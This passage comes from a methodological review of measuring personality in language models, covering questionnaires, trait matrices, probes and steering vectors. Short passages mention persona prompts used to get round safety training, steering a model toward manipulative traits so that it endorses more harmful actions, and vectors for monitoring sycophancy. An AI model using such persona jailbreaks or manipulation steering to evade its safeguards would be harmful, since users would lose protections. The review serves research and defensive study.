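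The correlation between questionnaire scores and estimates from the text is good evidence that both respond to the same instruction, but comparing it with the correlation in people is misleading. The human participants filled in a questionnaire and posted updates without being told what personality to show. The models' prompts covered the whole range of each trait, and a wider range raises correlations. The prompts also gave both measures a common cause. The requested trait level correlated about .77 on average with the estimates from the text, and at least .80 with the questionnaire scores in nearly all models. Two measures that correlate this strongly with the requested level would correlate with each other at about .62 (.77 × .80) even if they had nothing else in common.

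The 1,250 respondents share only 50 biographies, so they are a weaker sample than 1,250 respondents with separate biographies would be. Each respondent also kept the same instruction and answer format in every test. If a format shifted a model's answers on one questionnaire, it probably shifted them on the other too, which could raise the agreement between the two questionnaires.

Of the five claims, the study strongly supports the score claim, that prompts can move a questionnaire score by a large amount in the intended direction. It also supports part of the control claim, since the prompts changed what the models wrote, although the evidence that other traits stayed the same comes from the questionnaire. The study did not test decoding, and it offers little support for a disposition in the unprompted model because all the variation came from the prompts. The scores correlated with other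 tests much as human scores do, as we would expect if equivalence held, but a good imitation would produce the same correlations. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" and limit their claim of valid measurement to some models under specific prompting configurations.

### A matrix from simulated users

More recent work comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied user simulators, which are language models that play users so developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. The main dataset contained 75 personas, 40 of fictional characters and 35 of public figures.

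The researchers measured six facets, narrower traits within the Big Five such as assertiveness and emotional volatility. Each persona rated itself on a questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 described situations, and wrote open-ended answers. A different language model scored the open-ended answers, but the choices needed no judge because each option had a fixed score.

Measuring six facets with three methods each gives 18 scores, with 153 correlations between them. The researchers calculated a matrix of these correlations for each combination of four models and five ways of describing the persona, which makes 20 matrices. Each matrix contains 18 correlations between scores for the same facet, so there are 360 to test in all.

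| Part of each matrix | Correlations | Result over the 20 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Same facet, different methods | 18 | Average of .73; significantly above zero in 99% of tests |
| Different facets, different methods | 90 | Below the same-facet correlation in 79% of tests |
| Different facets, same method | 45 | Below the same-facet correlation in 71% of tests |

All three conditions held in 68 per cent of the tests. On two further datasets, whose personas came from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, they held in 75 and 63 per cent. The same-facet correlations averaged .69 and .61.

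These results are much better than those in the invented matrix. If a habit of answering had moved all six facets together, the different-facet correlations would have been as high as the same-facet ones. But the results varied by facet. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, so the other four must have passed all three conditions only about half the time. Creative imagination was the weakest, as its same-facet correlation exceeded the different-facet correlations within a method in just 18 per cent of tests. An assessor could reasonably use this procedure's score for respectfulness, but its score for creative imagination would need more work.

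The average also combines very different prompts. One of the five ways of describing a persona stated its traits outright. With those prompts, self-reported creative imagination correlated .91 with creative imagination as measured by choices in situations, compared with .48 to .59 for the other four. The .91 correlation shows that the models can carry a stated trait from one format into another, but they hadn't inferred the trait.

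The measures could also agree with each other without matching the intended character. When the prompt contained only a persona's quotations, without the name, the persona's behaviour matched its self-report fairly well, with an average correlation of .74 across its six facets. But across personas, the self-reports correlated only about .30 with ratings of the same characters by visitors to a personality website. Those ratings are rough, but a plausible explanation is that the models formed a consistent impression of each character from the quotations, and that this impression often differed from the one readers and viewers have.

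Zhang and colleagues caution that one model produced all three kinds of answer for each persona, so a shared style may account for some of the agreement. Their other checks suggest it can't account for all of it. In one, they compared each persona's choices in the situations with the self-reports of all 75 personas. The best match was the right persona 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. These results, too, are about personas that prompts created, not the models' default behaviour.

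### Knowing how traits go together

A model could also pass these tests by using facts about personality learned from descriptions of people in its training text, such as that talkative people are often sociable and anxious people often report bad moods. Given a hint that a character is shy, it can predict how that character would answer two questionnaires and what they would post online. The results would agree with each other, and different traits would stay apart as much as they do in the text. Austin and colleagues found that chatbots predict correlations between human scales about as well as experts do, which makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

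Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, asked four models to rate 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, such as "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable". The statements measured how useful the respondent finds the recommendations, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. To get varied ratings, the researchers assigned a random rating to one randomly chosen statement, then had the model rate the rest with the earlier ratings in view.

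The models generally passed tests of convergent and discriminant validity, though Llama 2 failed the convergent test. Since the models had never bought anything, they had presumably learned from text which opinions about shopping go together, and the random first answer determined which kind of customer they continued as. Li and colleagues take the results as evidence of psychological reasoning, which is a fair description, but the results don't justify saying that GPT-4o intends to buy something from Amazon.

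*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked more closely at how models use such knowledge. This is the study in which 14 models filled in questionnaires as real people, based on each person's answers to a different questionnaire. The researchers paired each correlation in the models' data with the matching one among the 272 people and fitted a line to the pairs. A slope of 1 means the models' correlations are as strong overall as people's, and a higher slope means the models exaggerate them.

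The slope was .52 for an instruction-tuned model with half a billion parameters and 1.53 for one with 14 billion. The larger model's correlations also closely resembled the human ones, with a correlation of .81 between the two sets. In a check with 50 participants, removing the questionnaires' names from the prompt made little difference to either figure, so the model didn't need the names to link related traits.

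We would expect a respondent who is making inferences to exaggerate correlations. Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate −.40 among people, and a forecaster predicts each person's satisfaction from their loneliness score alone. The predictions correlate −1 with loneliness because they depend on nothing else. The correlation among real people is weaker because their jobs, illnesses and families also affect their satisfaction.

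But there is a less interesting explanation for the exaggeration. Errors of measurement weaken human correlations, so the models might only be reproducing how strongly the traits would correlate without error. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x \alpha_y}}$$

Two scales with reliabilities of .80 and .70 and a correlation of .30 would correlate about .40 if they had no error. After this correction, the result depends on which scales the researchers include:

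| Scales included | Pairs of scales | Average slope, models of 7 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | .79 |
| The 12 with reliability of at least .60 | 62–66 | .92 |
| The 9 with reliability of at least .70 | 36 | .94 |
| The 5 with reliability of at least .80 | 10 | 1.30 |
| The 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.26 |

The paper concludes from the last two rows that the exaggeration is real. It argues that four subscales with only two items each have misleadingly low reliabilities, which makes the correction too large. That is a sensible reason to leave those four out, but leaving out the four least reliable subscales raises the average slope only to .92. The average exceeds 1 only when five subscales, and so ten pairs, remain. The larger models clearly produce stronger correlations than people's raw answers do, but it is less clear that they exaggerate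 the underlying relations between the traits.

*Beyond Persona Prompting* left two small language models unchanged but trained added components on 15,775 people's answers to 30 personality items. With these components, the models could respond according to any five trait scores. They then answered questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which were in this training. Each questionnaire correlated in the expected direction with the Big Five trait known to be most strongly linked to it. The added training contained no information about these links, so the models had probably learned them from text beforehand.

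Base models complicate this explanation. They learn from much the same text as their instruction-tuned versions, yet in the 18-model study they all failed the tests of convergent and discriminant validity. Base models can do well, however, when the prompt gives them more information. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference*, the 8-billion-parameter base Llama model had an uncorrected slope of 1.00 when the prompt contained a person's full questionnaire answers rather than a few lines of description. A defender of model personality could argue that instruction tuning creates something new, but the simpler explanation is that it makes models better at applying what they have already learned to the character in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language also help models emulate traits.

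Personas are useful in a user simulator, where developers want the model to work out how a shy user would behave. Researchers go wrong when they treat the same results as evidence that the model itself is shy. To distinguish a trait in the model from its ability to predict how people answer, an assessor could have the model answer as itself in many different contexts, and separately have it predict a stranger's answers. If both sets of answers had the same correlations, their human-like pattern would be no evidence of a trait in the model. The assessor could also test traits that people commonly believe go together but that are unrelated in human data. If the model's answers linked these traits, the model would be drawing on what people write about personality.

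### When the five human factors don't appear

Factor analysis tests discriminant validity item by item. It estimates each item's loading, which is how strongly answers to that item depend on an underlying dimension. In people, extraversion items load mainly on one dimension and agreeableness items on another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found no such separation when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered a 60-item questionnaire as 100 personas.

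The paper also reports how well the human structure fitted the answers. On the index it used, 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least .95. When each trait was a single dimension, GPT-4 scored .74 to .78, depending on whether it could see its earlier answers, and people scored .79. When the structure divided each trait into three parts, as the questionnaire's designers had intended, the index rose to .90 for people but fell to between .50 and .55 for GPT-4. Because people's answers also fell below the cut-off, comparing GPT-4 with people is more informative than comparing it with the cut-off. A hundred personas is a small sample for 60 items. In one condition, Llama 2 had an alpha of .94 but a fit of only .49, so items can be highly consistent without having the human structure.

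In a later paper, *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new tests for them instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument depends on measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way in two groups. Suppose respondent $i$ has trait level $\theta_i$ and gives item $j$ the answer

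$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\tau_j$ is the item's baseline, $\lambda_j$ is its loading and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. In the strict sense, a test is invariant if a person and a model with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer. Weaker versions require only equal loadings, or equal loadings and baselines.

For example, suppose an item has a loading of .8 in both groups, but a baseline of 1.0 in people and 1.8 in models because training has made models answer more positively. An average answer of 4.2 then corresponds to a trait level of 4 in people but only 3 in models. With equal loadings, an assessor could still compare changes in the trait between the groups, but not its levels. Claiming that a model is more agreeable than the average person requires both equal loadings and equal baselines.

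Similar average scores for models and people don't establish invariance. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on the Big Five are often close to the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that always chooses the same option can get a similar average after the assessor rescores the reverse-keyed items. A better test would be one that the model is likely to fail if the trait claim is false.

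If the structure found in human answers doesn't appear in the models' answers, that is strong evidence that the test doesn't measure the same five traits in those models as in people. An assessor then shouldn't read the scores as those traits or compare them with human norms. The models may still have stable tendencies. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and say that a failure of invariance means either that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in models, if it exists at all. Most of the 2023 results describe how answers vary across personas. Without personas, most answers hardly varied, so the researchers could run the analysis only when they set the model's first answer themselves.

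Recovering the human structure would not establish equivalence either. The specially trained models in *Beyond Persona Prompting* came close to that structure on items left out of their training. The similarity between their loadings and people's was about .85, where 1 would mean the same pattern, and roughly twice that of prompted personas. But the researchers gave the models trait scores that were correlated in the same way as human scores, so the result shows that a language model can simulate a human population.

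An assessor can also look for a single disposition without assuming that models have the five human personality traits. Suppose a model's self-reports, people's ratings of its conversations and counts from its logs all show that it often starts new topics. If these measures agree with each other more than with measures of how readily the model accepts a user's claims, that is evidence of a distinct tendency, even if the model's other behavior doesn't group into the human traits.

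## Testing whether a probe has found a trait or the text of the prompt

Self-reports, ratings and choices all depend on what a model writes when prompted. Researchers can record activations without asking the model to describe itself, but activations depend on everything in the prompt, and the prompts in these experiments usually describe a personality. A probe that predicts extraversion may therefore be detecting the prompt's description of extraversion rather than a trait of the model.

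### How a probe learns a direction

A linear probe predicts a trait score as $w^{\top} a + b$, where $a$ is the text's activation. Regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the predictions closest to the known scores of the training texts. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and the constant was 3. A text with the activation (0.8, 0.4) would get a predicted score of 4.2, and one with (0.1, 0.9) would get 2.3.

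Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe has thousands of weights. When there are fewer texts than weights, regression can almost always match the scores exactly, even if the scores are shuffled among the texts. A close fit to the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a trait. The test is whether the probe can predict scores for texts it wasn't trained on.

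Even when a probe identifies a trait correctly, the model may not use the information the probe has found. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave several small models the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each statement belonged to. Probes could identify the trait from about a fifth of the way through the network. The researchers then took the units in one layer of Llama 3 that responded most selectively to a trait and forced them to extreme values. For some traits, this switched the probe's reading to the intended trait more than 80 per cent of the time, but altering a single layer had almost no effect on the model's own answer. Even when they altered units throughout the network, the answer changed to the intended trait only about 50 per cent of the time at best, and it often became "extraversion" when they were aiming for another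 trait.

These probes also decoded the topic of a statement. "I like order" is about conscientiousness whoever says it, so decoding that topic doesn't show how conscientious the model is.

### What the Llama probe may have found

In Frising and Balcells's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B generated the trait scores for the 406 characters, the written explanations of those scores and the activations. (The researchers would have preferred scores and explanations from people, but recruiting hundreds of them is expensive.) The probe learned to predict the scores from Llama's activations while Llama processed those explanations. The probe can do this well as long as the scores and explanations are consistent with each other, even if the scores are wrong for every character.

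Llama also favored some answer options over others. The paper prints all 50 answers for two characters, Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley of *Downton Abbey*. Across these 100 answers, Llama chose "strongly agree" 15 times but never chose "strongly disagree" or the neutral option. If it did the same for the other characters, their emotional stability scores could range only from 12 to 42 on a scale from 10 to 50, because eight of the ten items are reverse-keyed.

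The explanations often repeat the questionnaire in other words. Lady Mary strongly agrees with "I like order" because she has "always been someone who appreciates structure and routine". A program that counted words such as "structure" and "routine" could probably estimate conscientiousness from such explanations without access to the activations. The researchers recorded the average activations over the prompt, the activations at its last token (the last fragment of text), and the average activations over the answer. The direction that steered most reliably came from the average over the prompt, which covers the words of the description.

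The descriptions can also reveal who the character is. Frising and Balcells told Llama to leave out names, then tested whether this was enough by showing ChatGPT-5 the descriptions of Tony Soprano and Lady Mary. It ranked the right character first both times, with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. The probe may therefore rely partly on what Llama knows about famous characters.

Two features of the study count against the idea that the probe merely recognises characters. First, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same total score, which blurs individual identities. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 give at most 41 different totals. (This also leaves at most 41 points for fitting thousands of weights, so the fit itself is uninformative.) Second, the directions cleanly separated single adjectives for the two ends of each trait, best in the middle and late layers,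 so they capture something that long explanations and single words have in common. But an adjective in a prompt also describes a personality, so this test shows that the probe can detect descriptions of a trait in a new form.

The steering results fit this reading. Steering worked on the forced-choice task, but five of the task's ten statements came from the questionnaire used to find the directions. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the vector had no observable effect at any strength. We would expect this if the vector acts like a faint description of a personality, because an explicit description would override it. The weak effect on open-ended writing is harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, personality may show only subtly there.

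### Controls for the text

An assessor can start by training a second predictor on the words of the same prompts instead of the model's activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for probes that predicted whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes did only modestly better than weighted word counts before the model had reasoned about the decision, but much better afterwards. If word counts predicted the extraversion of new characters with a correlation of .80 and activations with .84, most of the probe's success would be due to the text. A probe that clearly beat word counts still might not have found a trait, because activations can also encode aspects of the text that word counts miss, such as irony. A stricter baseline is another language model that predicts the score from the same prompt.

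The assessor should also test the probe on characters and wordings that it wasn't trained on, and put all the prompts about one character in either the training set or the test set. Holding out whole television series may be worthwhile, since characters such as Tony and Carmela Soprano share a setting and a way of talking. Choosing a layer by its test score would inflate the result, because the best of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers will look good partly by luck. *Why2Speak* therefore chose its layers using only the training data.

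Shuffling the scores shows how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets ten times, retrained the probe each time, and compared the errors:

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real scores}}{\text{average error with shuffled scores}}$$

If a probe is off by 0.3 points with the real scores and by 0.6 with shuffled ones, the proportional reduction in error is 0.5. This measure suits traits because it works for continuous scores.

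Shuffling labels within groups can also rule out a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Earlier states recovered it more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting how early a state came. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still did better with the real labels. Someone testing a trait probe could similarly shuffle extraversion scores among characters from one series, or among descriptions of similar length.

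Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related problem, which is that a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They defined

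$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learned the control task's random labels almost as well as the real ones.

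For a personality probe, the assessor would give each character a random label, "extravert" or "introvert", and keep it for every prompt about that character. Suppose the probe classified new prompts about the same characters with 90 per cent accuracy when trained on the real labels and 85 per cent when trained on the random ones. It would then mostly be recognising the characters. The control is informative only if the test includes characters from the training data. The activations contain no information about a new character's random label, so accuracy would drop to chance however flexible the probe was.

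*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its own method had the lowest selectivity of those it compared, which contradicted its other results. The representations themselves may also help a probe learn random labels. This is likely when the labels are assigned to characters, because even a simple probe can match each character to a random label if the activations encode who is speaking. Low selectivity would then not prove that the probe is too flexible, but it would still mean that the character's identity could explain the result.

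### Human ratings and ordinary dialogue

Frising and Balcells took their characters from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters, and these ratings offer a way to avoid the circularity. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used about 77 million of them in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They found directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5 7B by contrasting answers that expressed opposite poles of each trait. They then gave the model dialogue from 256 characters they hadn't used to find the directions. The dialogue contained almost no trait words.

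For each character, they correlated the model's readings on the 385 traits with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was .33, and 95 per cent of the correlations were positive. This is more convincing than predicting Llama's ratings from Llama's explanations, because the ratings came from people and the text didn't describe anyone's personality.

Their significance test shuffled the traits, in the same order for every character, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the observed median. But a probe that gave every character the same profile might also pass this test if volunteers rate most characters as, say, more brave than cowardly. Comparing each character's lines with another character's ratings would show how much of the .33 comes from such a shared profile.

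Qwen might also have recognised famous lines. The probe's mistakes suggest that recognition doesn't fully explain the results, since it scored Aladdin's clever talk as studious and disciplined, while the volunteers saw him as a spontaneous goof-off. Geng and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a "surface persona", the impression that a character's words give. They didn't test whether the model uses these directions when it writes.

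All of this concerns characters in the prompt, so an assessor who wants to learn about the model itself has to remove the persona text. That may leave little to predict, because a fixed model has the same activations at the end of a given prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences. One solution is to train several versions of a model to be more or less talkative and give them all the same neutral prompts. The text then couldn't explain any difference in the probe's readings.

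There is some evidence that findings from personas carry over to the default assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to compare four role-play personas with the assistant. Between 94 and 100 per cent of the features for tone had a consistent effect when the researchers used them to steer the assistant. This supports using personas to find features that can change a model's tone, but it doesn't show the model's usual level of any trait.

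### A direction found without trait labels

Researchers can also avoid trait scores by first finding the main ways personas differ and then naming them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the words of each role's answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

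They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance.

The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated above .92 between every pair of models. The second component was less consistent, with a correlation of .89 between Qwen and Llama but below .61 between Gemma and the other two. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were close to the consultant end of the first component and nearer the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average for fully played roles. Its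 direction was similar to that of the first component, with a cosine similarity above .71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

The agreement between models is impressive, but all three received the same roles and questions. The partial vectors may also have helped produce the first component, because they came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. In each model, at least 102 roles had both a full and a partial vector, so the data contained differences in how far the model had left the assistant role.

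Lu and colleagues also steered models along the axis. In the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when unsteered, but when steered away from the assistant end it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further made models mystical or theatrical. To keep Qwen and Llama closer to the assistant end, the researchers stopped the models' activations from falling below a typical value on the axis. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a persona to get round the models' safety training, without lowering performance on four benchmarks. These results support a control claim about how firmly a model stays in its assistant role, and the evidence is much stronger than for the Llama trait directions.

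The axis also tracks changes within a conversation. With simulated users, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, so a single reading depends heavily on what the user has just written. A single reading is enough for monitoring a conversation, but a claim about the model's disposition should rest on an average over a stated range of conversations, or on a pattern that recurs. The drift is such a pattern, because it appeared in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

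### Would other roles give another axis?

Principal component analysis finds the largest differences in the data it receives. If all 275 roles had been accountants, some timid and some domineering, the first component might have been dominance. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles ranging from small-scale to large-scale, and its main direction followed that scale. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was only .23 in one model and .35 in another. When the study removed the Assistant Axis from this direction, the remainder still closely matched the first component (.94 and .90).

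Results vary with the set of personas used. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the first component ran from a refusing persona to a frustrated one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) built its components from harmful personas and found that probes trained on those components worked better on new datasets than probes trained on the raw activations. A component can therefore be useful even if it is specific to the personas used to build it.

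Steering along the Assistant Axis changes behaviour in ways you would expect from its name, so the axis picks out something real. But the data don't justify calling it the main dimension of a model's personality in general. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis from the contrast with the default assistant rather than using the first component, which may be something else in another model. An assessor could recompute the axis from random halves of the role list, and then from a list that someone else wrote independently. The second test is more demanding, because both halves of one list reflect the same author's idea of what a role is.

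### A steadier score for the same trait

Since questionnaire scores change so much with the prompt, some researchers want to replace them with scores based on activations. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compare a model's activations under three prompts, which tell it to express a trait, to avoid it, or neither. With $h_{+}$, $h_{-}$ and $h_{0}$ for the average activations under these prompts, they calculate how far the neutral prompt lies along the line from avoiding the trait to expressing it:

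$$c = \frac{(h_{0}-h_{-})^{\top}(h_{+}-h_{-})}{\lVert h_{+}-h_{-}\rVert^{2}}, \qquad \hat{s} = s_{-} + c\,(s_{+}-s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are a judge model's average ratings, from 0 to 100, of the answers under the two instructed prompts. If $s_{+}$ is 90, $s_{-}$ is 10, and the neutral prompt lies 40 per cent of the way from $s_{-}$ to $s_{+}$, the score is 42.

They tested three models with ten sets of prompts for each method. These are the extraversion scores of two of the models when the questions varied, with standard deviations across the ten sets:

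| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Judged free text | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The activation score varied least for this trait and the others, which makes it the more reliable measure. The two models' activation scores differ by about 8 points, several times the standard deviations, whereas the 7-point gap on the longer questionnaire is smaller than Qwen's standard deviation alone. The comparison between methods isn't quite even, because the questionnaire variants reworded the same items while the activation variants used different questions about the trait.

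But the methods give different levels, and even different answers about which model is more extraverted. Qwen scores almost 20 points higher than Llama on judged free text, while Llama scores higher on the other three methods. We can't tell from a small standard deviation which method is right.

Ma and colleagues criticise questionnaires for confusing a performed persona with an intrinsic disposition, but both ends of their own scale come from prompts that told the model to perform a persona. If telling Qwen to be extraverted mainly makes it write more exclamation marks, a neutral answer with many exclamation marks may score closer to the extraverted end. They acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores and that the neutral activations may not lie on the line defined by the two ends. Their main claim is lower variance, and the results support it.

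An assessor could test what the activations add by repeating the calculation with word counts instead. If the neutral answers fell at the same point between the two instructed ones as they did with activations, the score might reflect only the model's choice of words.

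## Testing whether a steering vector changes the trait it names

Because a model may not use what a probe reads, a more direct test of a direction is to add it to the activations and see what changes. Many recent studies build their vectors with a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". It has six steps:

1. Contrasting instructions: a strong language model reads a short description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. It also writes 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it.
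2. Sampled answers: the target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Judge filtering: another model scores the answers for the trait, and the researchers drop those that don't match their instruction.
4. Difference of means: the researchers average the activations over each set of answers and subtract.
5. Choice of layer: they keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.
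6. Addition: they multiply the vector by a coefficient and add it to the activations while the model writes.

With $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ for the answers with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ for the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the words of answer $x$, the vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} h_\ell(x)$$

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, so if the outgoing answers are also longer, length becomes part of the "outgoing" vector. Using a judge to filter the answers makes the contrast cleaner, but it also builds the judge's criteria for the trait into the vector.

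Chen and colleagues demonstrated the vectors on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. They proposed them for monitoring as well as steering, since a model's position along a vector may show which trait it is about to express. Monitoring is a form of decoding, so it needs the same controls for the text of the prompt as any other probe. Steering needs controls of its own:

| Test | Explanation it can help rule out |
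|---|---|
| Coefficients in both directions | The vector only disturbs the model |
| A random vector of equal size | Any push this large would have the effect |
| Vectors for other traits | The vector changes the general tone |
| A plain prompt | The vector does no more than an instruction would |
| Coherence | The score reflects damaged text |
| Held-out situations | The effect is limited to questions like those used to build the vector |
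| A judge not used in extraction | The judge is recognising its own idea of the trait |

### Pushing in both directions

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the recipe to make ten vectors for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. A judge then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for four of the vectors:

| Vector | Coefficient −1 | No steering | +1 | +2 |
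|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing vector passes easily. The dependable vector also has an effect, but only the negative coefficient shows it, because the model already scores 93.5 without steering and has almost no room to rise. The self-interested vector has plenty of room but raises the score by only 13 points. Feng and colleagues attribute the small increase to safety training, though the vector could also be poor.

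They also turned the items of a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into scenarios, steered the model, and had a judge rate its answers from 1 to 5, so the scores are not self-reports. For most traits the scores correlated above .9 with the coefficient, which the paper presents as strong linearity. But a clearly curved relationship can also produce a correlation that high. The nervousness scores in the table rise by about 6, 33 and 51 points at successive steps, yet they correlate .95 with the coefficient. The results support a consistent rise in scores, but they don't show that doubling the coefficient doubles the effect.

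In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open models, using only positive coefficients. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful, were already strong without steering and barely changed with it. Without tests of negative coefficients, we can't tell whether those vectors represent the traits. Hyperbole was among the five traits that changed most in both models, perhaps because exaggeration is easy to produce and easy for a judge to notice.

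*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with three sparse-autoencoder features that were more active when the model answered as a manipulative persona than as a kind one. The model's average score on a questionnaire about the dark triad traits rose from 2.56 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. In dilemmas where the harm had little benefit, it endorsed 48 per cent of the harmful actions, up from 20 per cent.

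With the vector's sign reversed, the questionnaire score stayed almost the same (2.51), although it had plenty of room to fall, and endorsement of harm rose to 40 per cent. If steering in either direction makes a model endorse more harm, part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Random vectors

The simplest way to measure such a disturbance is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. The trait vector should change the score more than nearly all of a hundred random vectors. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this control, so their results can't separate the effect of a trait from the effect of adding any vector that large.

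Random vectors may be too weak a control, because most of their length can lie in directions where the model's activations vary little. A stricter control shuffles the labels. The researcher assigns the same answers to the two sets at random, takes the difference between the sets' mean activations, and scales the result to the length of the real vector. The shuffled vector comes from the same model and answers as the real one, but the trait no longer distinguishes the two sets.

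### Does the vector change other traits too?

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down on each of the Big Five traits. A judge model rated all five traits from 1 to 5 in the models' answers to an interview version of a Big Five questionnaire. Llama's openness vector raised openness by 3.1 points between the negative and positive settings, but it also lowered neuroticism by 3.5. Ministral's neuroticism vector changed extraversion by 1.2 points but neuroticism by only 0.7.

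One possible cause is overlap between the vectors, so Bhandari and colleagues tried several ways of removing it. The strictest made all five vectors perpendicular at once. If the rows of $D$ are the original vectors, scaled to length 1, the new ones are

$$D' = (DD^{\top})^{-1/2}D$$

The side effects remained. This table shows how much each perpendicular vector changed each trait in Llama, from the negative setting to the positive one:

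| Change in | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | **2.89** | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | **3.00** | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | **3.67** | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | **3.25** |

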